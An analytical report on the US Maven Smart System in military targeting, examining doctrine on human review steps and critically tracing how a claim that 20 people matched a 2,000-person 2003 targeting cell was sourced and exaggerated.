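# Staff Reductions in AI-Assisted Military Targeting and Planning, and the Time Left for Human Review

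## How a targeting cell works and where people review machine output

A targeting cell is the group in a military headquarters that turns intelligence into approved targets and assigns weapons to them. In the US forces, these groups now use the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that gathers data and proposes options but leaves the formal decision to a person. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) reported that roughly 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which she said had more than 2,000 staff.

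Software that finds targets faster gives people more targets to check, and a smaller staff has fewer people to check them, so each target could get less attention. But if most of the 2,000 people spent their days moving data from one computer to another, a headquarters could do without them without reducing scrutiny. Which is closer to the truth depends on what people in a targeting cell do and which of those tasks the software has taken over.

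### One target, from detection to damage report

Probasco lists the steps the corps practised: finding, identifying, and locating potential targets; filtering out any that are not lawful and valid; prioritizing the rest; assigning them to firing units; and firing. Analysts then examine the damage. The target might be, for example, a mobile missile launcher parked at the edge of a village.

A collection manager on the intelligence staff decides where to point the sensors before a satellite passes over. Traditionally, a trained analyst searches the whole image. In the XVIII Airborne Corps' workflow, a computer vision model searches it first and marks anything that looks like an object it has learned to detect, such as a launcher, towed gun, radar or ship. An analyst accepts or rejects each mark, and the rejections help developers improve the model. Christopher Chabrier-Montijo, a targeting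 officer in the corps, describes this routine in the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* (BAS-T is the detection tool). The image analysts see the marks at the same time as the field artillery intelligence officer, who links the intelligence staff to the people who control the guns.

An accepted mark establishes only that something shaped like a launcher is there, which is not enough to identify it as a target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the joint US targeting doctrine, defines positive identification as identification based on observing and analysing the target's characteristics, whether by eye, through its electronic emissions or by another physical technique. An analyst might check earlier images or intercepted signals to tell a working launcher from a wreck or a decoy. The intelligence officer can also have the target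 vetted, which means asking other intelligence staff or agencies whether the information behind it is accurate. According to the U.S. Army's *Army Targeting* (2023), vetting covers at least the target's identity, significance and location, the likely collateral damage, and what intelligence the strike would gain or destroy, but not legal questions. Joint doctrine makes vetting optional because vetting every target would strain the agencies and take effort away from the risky ones. Staff therefore routinely check some targets more closely than others, whether or not they use AI.

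Locating the launcher means fixing its position closely enough for a weapon to hit it. For precision weapons, a certified analyst measures its coordinates in three dimensions. Someone also has to estimate how long the launcher will stay put. Sensors have to keep it in view, because if they lose it, the staff must fix its position again.

The lawyer joins at the filtering step, which the staff call validation. The staff ask whether the target serves the commander's objectives and whether attacking it would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement. The targeting officer, the staff's technical expert on targeting, presents the case in consultation with the lawyer and the planners, and in Army units the commander approves it. The staff also check the target against the no-strike list, which holds protected places such as hospitals, schools, embassies and religious sites. The civil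 affairs officer, whose job is to understand the civilian surroundings, helps identify what belongs on it. A separate list holds restricted targets, which are valid but carry conditions, such as a ban on striking them by day or with certain weapons.

To prioritize a target, the cell mostly compares it with documents the commander has already signed. One ranks the kinds of target whose loss would help most, another sets how recent and accurate a report must be, and a third gives guidance on how to attack. If launchers rank near the top of the first document, the launcher in our example moves up the queue.

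A weaponeer then works out which weapon would produce the wanted effect and how many it would take. Trained and certified staff can properly estimate civilian harm only after this step, because the harm depends on the weapon. Their estimate can change the strike. *Targeting*, a set of teaching slides (Van Hoofstat, 2018), shows a sample card for a headquarters in a scenario around Tripoli. The card pairs the target with a 500-pound bomb, lists what appear to be casualty estimates of 250 by day and 12 by night, and permits only a night attack. Under joint doctrine, the decision does not rest on a number alone, and when the expected harm exceeds a threshold for the theater, the Secretary of Defense or the President decides.

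In an older edition of its instruction on collateral damage, the U.S. Department of Defense notes that positive identification is not primarily the job of the analyst who estimates the damage. The analyst starts from an identification someone else has made. If that identification is wrong, even a careful estimate may be about the wrong object, and the lawyer and the commander who use the estimate will be relying on the same error.

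The commander gives final approval for the strike and can delegate that authority. After the firing unit receives the order, the people controlling the engagement watch for changes around the target until the weapon arrives. Analysts then look for damage, and their first report confirms the impact and roughly estimates the damage. Doctrine generally does not treat that report as enough to justify a second attack unless it confirms a miss.

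### What Maven does in this chain

Maven has a different function at nearly every one of these steps. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes a single map that combines drone video, radar, signals intelligence and documents. US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources in its version in 2024. Detected objects appear in yellow boxes. A user can select one, see which aircraft or guns can reach it, and compare them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The software proposes an order for these options. Probasco adds that the system also carries requests from the analyst up through the chain of command to the firing unit, and stores the damage assessments afterwards.

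Much of the staff saving seems to come from work that doesn't involve judgment. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who founded the program, has said that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Defense Department's chief AI officer, said that getting from detection to strike used to involve eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Both men have reason to praise the system, and Cukor's percentages sound more like an impression than a measurement. But if they are even roughly right, a cell could cut many staff and keep all its reviewers.

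When analysts search an image themselves, the search is also a check. The model draws no yellow box around a launcher it fails to detect, and analysts save time by not examining the rest of the image, so nobody sees the omission. Relying on analysts alone may have been worse, though. In 2022 the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's imagery. At that scale, most of the area outside the yellow boxes would have gone unexamined anyway.

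Language models, AI systems trained on text that can summarize, answer questions and draft plans, are a later addition, and accounts of their role differ. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models can take in thousands of detections, find patterns across time and help analysts develop courses of action. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM*, from March 2026, describes the model in Maven as a sophisticated interface that coordinates the other parts and makes no targeting recommendations of its own. The disagreement matters for review because an analyst can check a yellow box by looking at the picture inside it, but has no single picture to check when a model has drawn a pattern from thousands of boxes.

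Defense One reports that, by policy, humans must still select every target. In the workflow these sources describe, people also accept or reject the labels, validate the target, choose the weapon and authorize the strike. At each of those points, Maven's output is a recommendation that a person can accept or reject. How much thought people give a recommendation before accepting it depends on which one it is.

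### Three acts that people call review

Claims about "human review" run together at least three acts: confirming a label on an image, validating a target, and authorizing a strike.

To confirm a label, an analyst checks it against the image, and perhaps against a second image from a different sensor. The analyst needs enough training to tell a launcher from a fuel truck. CSIS says Maven makes this check quick and straightforward. CSIS gives no time, but a few seconds seems plausible for a clear image.

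Validating a target requires evidence that the image does not contain. Staff cannot tell from a sharp photograph of a roof who works in the building, or whether it changed hands last year. They need recent intelligence about how people use the building, as well as the no-strike list, the rules of engagement and the commander's guidance. Several people hold this information, so the time validation takes depends heavily on whether someone has already gathered it into a file.

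A commander who authorizes a strike judges a specific attack, with a specific weapon at a specific time. The launcher in our example may be a valid target at both noon and midnight, but the commander could reasonably refuse the noon strike because the village market is open. The decision depends on the harm estimate, the value of destroying the launcher today, the position of friendly forces, and current information about who is nearby. Some of this evidence becomes outdated within minutes, so doing this step early is of limited use.

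The limited timings available suggest that the three acts do not speed up together. In his Field Artillery Association article, Chabrier-Montijo writes that the new tools cut the lifecycle of a target from days to minutes. He also reports that in a January 2023 exercise the corps showed it could complete the review of a sensitive target, the kind that goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President, within two hours. That is fast for such a review but much longer than "minutes", and he does not say how much of the time was spent on deliberation and how much on passing files along.

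The same ambiguity affects a goal the Army has set itself. Probasco writes that its leaders hope to reach a thousand "high-quality decisions" an hour, which she describes as choosing and dismissing targets. Chabrier-Montijo describes the exercises that carry this name as a way to stress analysts by injecting thousands of detections. The results go to an Army laboratory and the geospatial agency to improve the models. Much of that work sounds like label confirmation. An analyst who rejects 900 bad boxes in an hour has made 900 decisions without anyone validating a target or authorizing a strike.

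US training still covers the steps of targeting separately. The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (August 2026) covers vetting and validation in one lesson, weaponeering in another, the estimate of civilian harm in a third, and the commander's decision in a fourth.

### Prepared targets and newly found ones

When these acts take place depends on how the target was found. Doctrine separates deliberate targeting, for targets the staff already know about and have planned to strike, from dynamic targeting, for targets found too late to include in the plan. A bridge or a headquarters building is usually a deliberate target. Our launcher, if it drove out of a shed this morning, is a dynamic target, and the staff will probably have to redirect forces already in action to hit it.

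For a prepared target, most of the review happens long before the strike. According to the U.S. Army manual, joint headquarters may take weeks to months to develop a target, while tactical units may take minutes to hours. Defense One, following the Economist journalist Shashank Joshi, describes an intelligence directorate that builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with no-strike lists. Weaponeers, lawyers and planners then each work through it. On the day of the strike, under joint doctrine, the staff only have to confirm, change or cancel the earlier decisions. By then the earlier review may be out of date. The Army manual and joint doctrine both call for fresh checks as the situation changes, but a reviewer who sees an approved file has some reason to assume that the hard questions have already been settled.

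Staff have to complete the whole sequence for a newly found target before the target moves. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore advise making as many decisions as possible in advance. The commander sets priorities, standards of evidence and acceptable risk for a class of targets, such as launchers, before anyone has found a particular one. The staff on shift must still judge whether those decisions apply to a specific launcher, for example one beside a village.

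Skipping the preparation does not save time. In *Maintaining the Purpose of Targeting Products for Effective Execution in the JAGIC*, Rodriguez (2024) argues that when leaders treat all targeting as dynamic, as they sometimes do, coordination in the division's air-ground center takes longer and important targets escape.

Time-sensitive targets, the high-priority ones that forces must strike quickly, involve both deliberate and dynamic targeting. Staffs usually attack them dynamically, but the Army manual says that success depends on considerable deliberate planning, and that such targets should be few because each one requires so many resources. The 2003 cell handled these targets, so it would not be surprising if it had a large staff for a small number of strikes.

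The distinction also makes it harder to count the staff involved. According to the Army manual, Army units typically lack the people and equipment to develop targets to the joint standard, and may need outside help. A corps cell of 20 that strikes prepared targets uses files, lists and harm estimates that people outside the cell may have spent months producing, and the 20 does not include them.

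## The exercise claim: 20 people matching more than 2,000

The comparison between 20 people and 2,000 comes from a short passage in Probasco's study of how the Army and a group of software companies built the Maven Smart System. She wrote it for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. Most of the study concerns contracts, leadership and how engineers worked alongside soldiers. She writes early on that the details of Maven and its use are not her focus, and that publishing them would be inappropriate while the military is using the system. The comparison appears on the fourth page, as background on why the software deserved a case study.

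### What the study reports

Probasco writes that the XVIII Airborne Corps has "demonstrated an ability to match the performance" of the 2003 cell, which she says is widely viewed as the most efficient in US military history. The corps did so with "roughly 20 people in its targeting cell", compared with "more than two thousand staff members" in the 2003 cell.

These phrases may not refer to the same kind of people. A cell can benefit from staff who work elsewhere, and the 2003 cell was one part of a larger air operations center. The figure of 20 may also leave people out. During the exercises, Probasco's team watched engineers from the software companies work next to soldiers and marines, teaching them to use Maven and asking what frustrated them. At least 21 companies helped build the system, and some interviewees put the number as high as 70. An engineer who helps a soldier operate the software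 during an exercise is doing some of the cell's work that day, though not every programmer should be counted as targeting staff.

It is also unclear what the corps matched. Probasco gives no endnote for the passage and no measure of performance. She doesn't report how many targets the 20 people handled, how often they were wrong, or how long anyone spent on review. In her conclusion she instead describes an "efficiency comparable to the best" in recent US history, with two thousand fewer staff. Efficiency normally means output per person, but she can't have meant that, because a cell of 20 that was only as efficient as a cell of 2,000 would do one percent of the work. More likely, both "performance" and "efficiency" refer to speed, since the corps likes to cite a time when describing its own progress. If so, 20 people moved a target through the steps about as fast as the 2003 cell did, which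 would be impressive but would not tell us how many targets they could handle in a day or how carefully they checked each one.

The passage seems to be based mainly on interviews. Between June 2023 and February 2024, the team spoke to current and former members of the corps, officials in the Pentagon's intelligence office, and contractors who had worked on Maven. They also attended one exercise, in June 2023, which Probasco describes as an interim development exercise. To protect her interviewees' privacy, she doesn't attribute quotations to them, so a reader can't tell who supplied the figure of 2,000 or whether that person had served in the 2003 headquarters.

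CSET worked under an agreement with the corps and a Johns Hopkins University laboratory, and the corps shared data from Maven with the team. This could make the claim more or less reliable. The team may have seen supporting numbers that it couldn't print, but most of the people it interviewed had built, sold or championed the system. Probasco reports some things that her hosts might have preferred to leave out, such as operators switching algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling, and there is no reason to think she made Maven sound better than her sources did. Still, the passage reports what people close to the program believed, and outsiders can't check the claim from what she published.

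### The Scarlet Dragon exercises

The corps developed Maven through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The series began in 2020 as a tabletop exercise in the basement of the corps' headquarters, according to *Scarlet Dragon Links Military, Industry to Test Artificial Intelligence for Warfighters*, the U.S. Department of War's account of the December 2025 round. In late 2020, soldiers and marines used commercial satellite images and an algorithm to find an inflatable tank in the open on the corps' base. The system sent the tank's data to a Marine missile launcher, which hit the tank.

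Brig. Gen. John Cogbill, the corps' deputy commander, described the exercises at an August 2024 conference covered in Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. He said the "digital target pass", in which the system sends a target's data to the unit that will fire, took 743 minutes in 2020 and that the corps could now do it in under a minute.

By then the corps was holding an exercise nearly every three months, as MeriTalk (2024) reported from the same speech. Probasco writes that staff start with basic simulations and work up to real units firing live rounds at practice targets. The developers work to the same 90-day cycle, so they learn quickly from each exercise whether their latest changes help.

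In an exercise with practice targets, the organizers know where they put each tank, so they can tell whether the algorithm missed one, which is often impossible in war. They can also time each step and check whether an Army computer can send coordinates to a Marine launcher. If the software fails, nobody gets hurt, and the engineers can fix it before the next round.

But the exercise mostly leaves out the harder parts of review. No civilians live on a firing range, so the staff have no real civilian harm to estimate and don't need to find out whether the building behind a target became a school last year. The organizers have in effect validated the target before the exercise begins. The staff also know that accepting the wrong object won't kill anyone, which probably makes it easier to accept targets quickly. In the exercise, success meant recognizing an inflatable tank as a tank and firing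 a missile at it, although in a real war it would be a decoy that a good analyst would reject.

Later rounds have been more demanding. Cogbill said that since early 2023 the exercises have helped the Pentagon practise passing a target from a task force up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Simulations can also include civilians and protected sites, but in a simulation the lawyer's file contains only what the organizers wrote into it. Neither Cogbill nor Probasco says how often the staff caught a bad target.

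The corps did not design Scarlet Dragon to compare staff sizes. Cogbill called the early rounds a "pickup game", and Sean Benson, the corps' senior imagery technician, told the U.S. Department of War that Scarlet Dragon is "not an exercise with defined timelines or deliverables". That flexibility lets software developers drop ideas that fail and try others. A fair test of staffing would give the same set of targets to a large cell without Maven and a small cell with it, and count how many each got right. None of these accounts describes such a test, and the corps could not have run one against the 2003 cell, which had worked in a different war twenty years earlier.

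### A thousand decisions an hour

Right after the comparison, Probasco mentions the Army leaders' hope of a thousand decisions an hour, and other writers often merge the two. The thousand would include decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them, and she reports no exercise in which anyone achieved that rate. She assigns the work to firing units, not to the 20 people in the targeting cell, and doesn't say whether the goal is a thousand for each unit or for all of them together.

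The reported real-world output is far lower. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, reviews a book on Maven by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. He reports that the corps, with Maven's help, passed 70 possible targets to Ukraine on some days and 267 on its record day. The corps could perhaps have found more, since Ukraine had a limited number of weapons to fire at them.

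Manson has given higher figures for the system as a whole. According to GZERO Media (2026), she said Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 a day with them. Even 5,000 a day is only about 208 an hour across more than 20,000 users. A system can also "process" a target without a person making any decision about it. Manson also said people were gradually losing the ability to verify the results as the pace increased.

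### What one officer could decide in an hour

Manson's *AI Warfare is Already Here*, published by Bloomberg Businessweek in February 2024, reported on the corps before CSET did. In it, a senior targeting officer estimated that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven, against 30 without it. Wikipedia's *Project Maven* still repeats the estimate. The officer described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Kraus quotes the same words from Manson's book and takes them as a sign that Maven lets people play a smaller part in targeting, which narrows the gap between assisted and fully automated targeting.

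This is one man's guess about his own work, but it concerns review more directly than the comparison with 2003 because it is about a person making decisions. His pace rose by a factor of about 2.7, which cut the average time per target from two minutes to 45 seconds. Whether he was checking less carefully depends on how he used to spend the two minutes. If he spent 90 seconds opening other systems and copying coordinates, he now has more time to think about each target, but if he spent most of the two minutes looking at the evidence, he now has much less. "Accept. Accept. Accept." sounds like the second case, though he may have been describing a run of easy targets.

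At his rate, a thousand decisions an hour would take 13 officers doing nothing else. So 20 people could just about reach the Army's number if each decision needed only a glance from one person, but not if each target needed a lawyer, a weaponeer and a commander.

The accuracy figures from the same period make quick acceptance look risky. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time in tests, while the corps' human analysts managed 84 percent. It also says that the training data emphasized deserts and that Maven did worse in other surroundings. Soldiers similarly told Probasco that an algorithm's performance slipped when the weather changed, and that they worked with the developers to improve it.

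The summary doesn't explain what the 60 percent measures, which greatly affects how much human review could help. Suppose there are 100 launchers in a set of images. If the figure means that Maven marks 60 of them, then staff who look only at the marks will never find more than 60, however long they spend on each one. Analysts searching the whole set themselves would find 84. But if Maven marks nearly all of the launchers and gives 40 of them the wrong label, an analyst who examines each mark could correct most of the mistakes. In that case, a little more review time would improve accuracy a lot, and accepting marks in rapid succession would lose that improvement.

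Neither the 60 percent nor the 84 percent figure measures how often the machine or the analysts identified a launcher that wasn't there. A model could find every launcher and still have a high rate of false alarms. Kraus reports that in Maven's early days, when special operators were using it on drone video, more than half of its detections were incorrect.

All of these figures are now old. Cogbill said in August 2024 that the algorithms were tested every 90 days against a 2020 baseline and improved every time, but MeriTalk's report of his speech gives no scores. CSIS wrote in 2026 that by all accounts Maven's performance had improved dramatically since the corps' exercises, but it gave no accuracy figure either. In The Economist's *Intelligence software led to military targeting machines*, published during the 2026 war with Iran, an officer claims that Maven and similar tools tend to be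 better than a harried analyst at identifying civilian objects. The officer may be right, since computer vision has improved a lot since 2024, and Maven would probably score above 60 percent on the same test now. But a developer's test on familiar images and an officer's impression don't show how well Maven works on a new battlefield, where soldiers have seen it perform worse before.

### How the claim changed as people repeated it

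CSET itself was among the first to reword the comparison. In its web summary of the study, it credits the corps with matching the best "artillery firing efficiency" of recent times while using "nearly two thousand fewer soldiers". This describes the 2003 staff as soldiers and the achievement as one of artillery, although the 2003 cell was part of an air campaign's headquarters.

The Army Times article from the same month reported that 20 soldiers had managed "the same workload" as the 2,000 staff, who had covered a wide area and numerous targets during the invasion. This is a much stronger claim than Probasco's. Two cells can take equally long to process a launcher even if one handles five launchers a day and the other handles 500. To match the workload, the 20 soldiers would have had to handle as many targets as the 2003 cell, and Probasco never wrote that they did. The article also quotes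 CSET as saying that the ultimate goal is to help a commander process "1,000 tactical decisions an hour". Those words are not in the study, and they apply the figure of 1,000 to a single commander, whereas the study applies it to firing units. The headline applies it to "small Army teams", combining the figure of 1,000 decisions with that of 20 soldiers.

Later versions drop other qualifications. Wikipedia's account says the 2003 operation used a targeting cell with roughly 2,000 staff. It omits the phrase "benefitted from", which left open the possibility that most of these people worked outside the cell. Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare* (2026) follows the workload claim directly with the thousand decisions an hour, and calculates this as one every 3.6 seconds. That is a person's pace only if one person makes all thousand decisions. Sandboxx's *Maven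 AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* describes Maven as already able to nominate up to 1,000 targets, although the figure of a thousand was originally a hope.

Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive* has the version most likely to mislead. It applies the comparison to the 2026 war with Iran and describes the 2003 staff as "2,000 intelligence analysts", where Probasco wrote "staff members". Analysts check whether a launcher is really a launcher, so replacing 2,000 of them with 20 people would have removed nearly all of the Army's reviewers. But "staff members" could have included large numbers of people who kept communications running, moved data or planned flights, in which case the Army might have removed very few reviewers.

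More careful writers have also treated the passage as a measurement. CSIS quotes it accurately, but calls it the "most striking publicly available measure" of Maven's productivity gains and says it comes from an assessment of the system's impact in the 2023–2024 exercises. But Probasco's team attended only one exercise and set out to study how the software came about. CSIS adds no new evidence for the comparison. In the same explainer, CSIS also concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigor or the quality of judgment, on the grounds that the interface lets people validate the AI's labels. But the officer who said "Accept. Accept. Accept." could have rejected any of those recommendations, so having the option to reject them doesn't show how much thought people give before accepting.

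CSET's 2026 report, *Beyond Targeting*, also lists the 2024 study among its sources. Every version of the comparison that gives an origin leads back to the same passage, so its appearance in half a dozen places doesn't show that several people have confirmed it.

Maven has changed since the 2023 comparison, which might well understate what the current version can do. Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026) reported that by September 2026 all US combatant commands were using the software and the Pentagon was extending it to logistics and budgeting. When Al-Monitor (2026) covered Maven's part in the war with Iran, the Pentagon and Palantir, which builds most of the system, declined to comment on how it had performed.

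### One-tenth of the staff, or one-hundredth

Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel who was the corps' chief of fires, has given a much smaller figure for the reduction in staff. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, describes him as one of Maven's key architects. According to The Economist, he said on a podcast that military staff using Palantir's system in a classified study had needed only a tenth as many people to plan an operation as large as the Iraq war. He added that this would have improved since. The Economist's article names neither the podcast nor the study.

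One-tenth of 2,000 is 200 people, ten times as many as the corps reportedly needed. The two claims are compatible because they concern different work. O'Callaghan was talking about planning cells, which plan a whole operation, and Probasco was writing about a targeting cell that reacts to urgent targets. The software may save more labor in targeting. But O'Callaghan led the corps' work on Maven and was one of three people whom Probasco thanks for giving multiple interviews. If he had a study showing a hundredfold saving, he would probably have mentioned that instead. A claim based on a study, even a secret one, also deserves somewhat more weight than a claim with no stated basis.

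Other officials have given their own figures. According to CSIS, an anonymous official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models make it five times faster again. A European general told The Economist that his side was moving from ten targets a day to 300 and hoped to reach 3,000.

There is some reason to doubt round multiples like these. CSIS writes that striking more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran was a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies an earlier limit of about 100 targets a day. Yet The Economist puts American offensive sorties (single flights by one aircraft) on the first day of serious fighting in 2003 at around 1,300. Several aircraft often attack one target, and the force in 2003 was much larger, but 13 sorties per target seems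 like a lot.

The multiples also measure different things.

| Source of the figure | What changed | Size of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting officer in the corps, in Wikipedia | Targets one person decides on per hour: 30 to 80 | 2.7 times |
| O'Callaghan, in The Economist | Staff needed to plan an Iraq-scale operation | 10 times |
| European general, in The Economist | Targets per day: 10 to 300 | 30 times |
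| Geospatial agency official, in CSIS | Speed of targeting, with computer vision and language models | 50 times, if the two gains multiply |
| Probasco | Staff of a targeting cell: more than 2,000 to about 20 | 100 times |
| Cogbill, in Army Times | Minutes to pass a target's data to the firing unit: 743 to under 1 | More than 743 times |

None of these figures is a published measurement, and nearly all the people who gave them had some stake in the software. The pattern is still plausible, because the largest gain is in sending data, which computers do extremely well, and the smallest is in the only row about an individual deciding on targets.

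Faster decisions therefore seem unlikely to explain a hundredfold cut in staff. If each person decides 2.7 times as fast, a cell that needed 100 people to make its decisions in 2003 would still need about 37 for the same number of targets. To get down to 20, it would have to handle fewer targets, leave some decisions to people outside the cell, or spend less time on each target than the officer did. Removing everyone who only moved data would greatly reduce the total staff, but the cell would still need about 37 people to make decisions.

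## What the 2003 records say about the larger staff

The targeting cell of 2003 seems to have had about 25 people. Orban, a sergeant in the air command's public affairs office, called it a "25-person team" in *Time-sensitive targeting adds combat flexibility*. He described officers at work in the combined air operations center, the headquarters in Saudi Arabia that ran the air campaign over Iraq. Twenty-five is close to the size of the corps' cell in Probasco's comparison and about one-eightieth of her figure for 2003.

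The U.S. Air Force's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), a 30 April compilation of wartime statistics by the command's analysts, puts the whole center's staff at 672 before the war and 1,966 on 21 March, the day the large-scale air strikes began. "More than two thousand" therefore probably describes the whole center, perhaps with some of the people who supported it from other bases.

This is an inference, because nothing Probasco published ties her figure to the center. But a cell can't have more members than the headquarters that contains it, so the 2,000 must include people who did other jobs, unless the center kept growing after 21 March and assigned nearly everyone to one cell.

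The Air Force's analysts also counted 1,857 Air Force personnel in command and control across the whole theater, and another 1,356 in intelligence. Someone who remembered a figure of about two thousand could have been thinking of the first number. In that case, too, the 2,000 would be the people in the network around the cell.

### What the rest of the center did

The Air Force's figures cover 720 hours, from 19 March to 18 April, in which coalition aircraft flew 41,404 sorties, nearly 1,400 a day. Each day the center's planners wrote an air tasking order to tell every unit what to fly, where and when. The land, sea, air and special operations commanders nominated 30,542 aim points over the month, and the staff put 25,240 on the joint target list.

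Tankers flew about 9,000 of the sorties and passed more than 400 million pounds of fuel, so planners had to match tankers with the aircraft that would need them. The analysts estimated that the airspace staff managed around 1,200 control measures a day, such as reserved routes and altitudes, and kept aircraft clear of about 750 Tomahawk cruise missiles. The command's rescue center ran 55 missions and saved 73 people. Other staff worked on propaganda, including 31.8 million leaflets.

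The last page of the command's compilation of statistics names more than 30 people who helped produce it, which is more than Orban counted in the targeting cell.

Not all of the 1,966 staff were experienced reviewers, and only about 43 percent had formal training for work in an air operations center. *Team reduces civilian casualties with exact targeting* (Stutz, 2003) reports that the time-sensitive targeting team made the estimates of civilian harm itself. The team's senior sergeant, Douglas Frickey, told Stutz that this work required intense attention and that the only training available was on the job. Current doctrine reserves the estimating for trained and certified staff, so a modern cell may well be better qualified for this step than the larger staff of 2003.

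### One mission every 51 minutes

The air command carried out 156 missions against time-sensitive targets, which it defined as weapons of mass destruction (102 missions), Iraqi leaders (50) and terrorists (four). It used the same tools for another 686 missions against dynamic targets, which were mobile or otherwise important but fell outside those three categories. Together that makes 842 missions in 720 hours, an average of about one every 51 minutes.

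The total is more reliable than the split between time-sensitive and dynamic targets. Spedero (2004), a Navy officer who flew 22 missions in the war, wrote in *Time Sensitive Targeting*, a paper for the Naval War College, that controllers labelled many of his targets time-sensitive when they didn't meet the criteria. Before the war, commanders had listed a fourth category of time-sensitive target, air defenses, without specifying which ones counted, and controllers interpreted it broadly. The Air Force's table has no such category, so its analysts may have moved those missions into the dynamic count.

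Spedero repeats the figures of 156 and 686, but he took them from the Air Force, so he doesn't confirm them independently. StrategyPage (2003), a military news site, put the number of diverted bombers at "fifty or more" without citing a source. That figure might cover only the leadership strikes.

If 25 people were on duty at all times, the cell worked 18,000 person-hours (25 × 720), or about 21 per mission. Frickey said his team provided estimates around the clock, so it must have worked in shifts, but Orban doesn't say whether the 25 were one shift or the full roster. If they were the full roster, split into two 12-hour shifts, the figure falls to about 11 person-hours per mission.

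Neither number measures how long anyone spent studying a target. The same people tracked friendly forces to prevent attacks on their own side, and they presumably spent some of each shift waiting. They also worked on targets that never became missions. Gary Backes, the lieutenant colonel who coordinated the cell's tracking of ground targets, told Orban that the cell might get a phone call from the United States requesting a strike on some location within 45 minutes. An aircrew might also report the enemy and ask to attack immediately. If the cell examined a request for half an hour and turned it down, the Air Force's count of executed missions would not include that work.

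This could change the result a lot. If, for illustration, the cell considered four targets for each one it struck, it would have considered 3,368 targets and spent about five person-hours on each. In the planned part of the campaign, the staff's final target list was 17 percent shorter than the list of nominations, but the rejection rate for urgent requests could have been very different.

Even so, the pace was slow compared with the thousand decisions an hour that the Army hopes for. Spedero cites a B-1 bomber's strike on a suspected leadership meeting on 7 April, which took 45 minutes from identification to bombs on target. StrategyPage gives a usual range of twenty minutes to an hour. If 45 minutes was typical, the cell was handling, on average, about one request at a time that would end in a strike. Some nights were surely much busier. But a staff of 25 with one or two such requests,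 plus some it would reject, could discuss each of them in a way that an officer working through a queue of detections can't.

### How much of the center the cell needed

If the whole center's 1,966 people each worked 12 hours a day, they put in about 708,000 person-hours over the month, or roughly 840 for each of the same missions. That is 40 times the figure for the cell.

The larger figure is misleading because it divides the hours of the whole staff, including every tanker planner and airspace controller, by a small fraction of the sorties. Divided by all 41,404 sorties, the same hours come to about 17 per sortie. Comparing 20 people with 2,000 makes the same mistake, because it measures the staff of an entire air war against the output of one cell.

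There is still a case for counting the whole center, because the cell had no aircraft of its own and depended on the rest of the center to put them in the air. For dynamic targets, it redirected aircraft that planners had already sent up for other purposes, with fuel, bombs and a clear route. Backes gave Orban the example of a B-1 returning from a scheduled bombing mission. The cell sent it to strike a leadership target elsewhere in Iraq and then, because it still had bombs, to help Army troops under attack by the Republican Guard.

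But even without any time-sensitive or dynamic targets, the center would still have had some 40,000 sorties to plan and would have kept nearly all of its staff. Software that let the cell shrink would therefore have reduced that staff very little. For a claim about savings, this matters more than whether the cell relied on the staff's work.

A rough way to estimate the cell's share of the center's staff is by its share of the sorties. Its 842 missions equal about 2 percent of the sorties, and 2 percent of the center's staff is about 40 people. Adding the cell's own 25 gives 65. This is probably too low, because a mission can involve several aircraft and an urgent strike likely needs more support than an average flight. But even if the true share were five times as large, the cell would have used the equivalent of about 225 people.

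### Speed, approval and errors

Probasco claims that the corps matched this cell's performance, so it matters how the cell worked and how well. The cell already had software that brought much of the information together. In a demonstration for Orban, Backes picked a mobile radar truck on the southern outskirts of Baghdad. With a few clicks he could call up satellite photographs and maps, lists of the strike and surveillance aircraft in the air, and inventories of their weapons.

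That sounds a lot like Maven's display, so the 2003 cell is a poor baseline for what targeting staff could do without such tools. The clearest difference is at the start of the process, where Maven uses computer vision to search the images and Orban mentions no similar tool.

The cell was also fast because commanders had changed who could approve a strike. *Why Won't You Drop, Damn You!?* (Kindley, 2004) reports that in Afghanistan, pilots with satellite-guided bombs could wait up to two hours while a headquarters in Florida confirmed the coordinates and estimated the civilian harm. For Iraq, commanders in the theater received much more authority. The UK Ministry of Defence (2003) reported that this included the power to attack time-sensitive targets rapidly as intelligence came in. A two-hour wait is longer than the entire 45-minute strike of 7 April, so this change may have saved more time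 than any software did.

Senior officials still reviewed the riskier strikes. Frickey said that when the team expected high collateral damage, its report went automatically up the chain of command, in some cases as far as the Secretary of Defense. Human Rights Watch reported that the Secretary had to personally approve strikes expected to cause more than thirty civilian casualties. It is less clear how strikes below that threshold were reviewed. Orban writes that the cell worked with other planners in the center before any attack received approval.

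Kindley, a Navy officer, lists three checks that a time-sensitive target had to pass: positive identification, no friendly troops nearby, and no undesirable effects on other people or buildings. But he says the person responsible for these checks was "poorly defined". He also asks whether commanders had overreacted to the delays in Afghanistan and given too much freedom to the people at the front. Both accounts could be right if several people took part in the checks but nobody was clearly responsible for the result.

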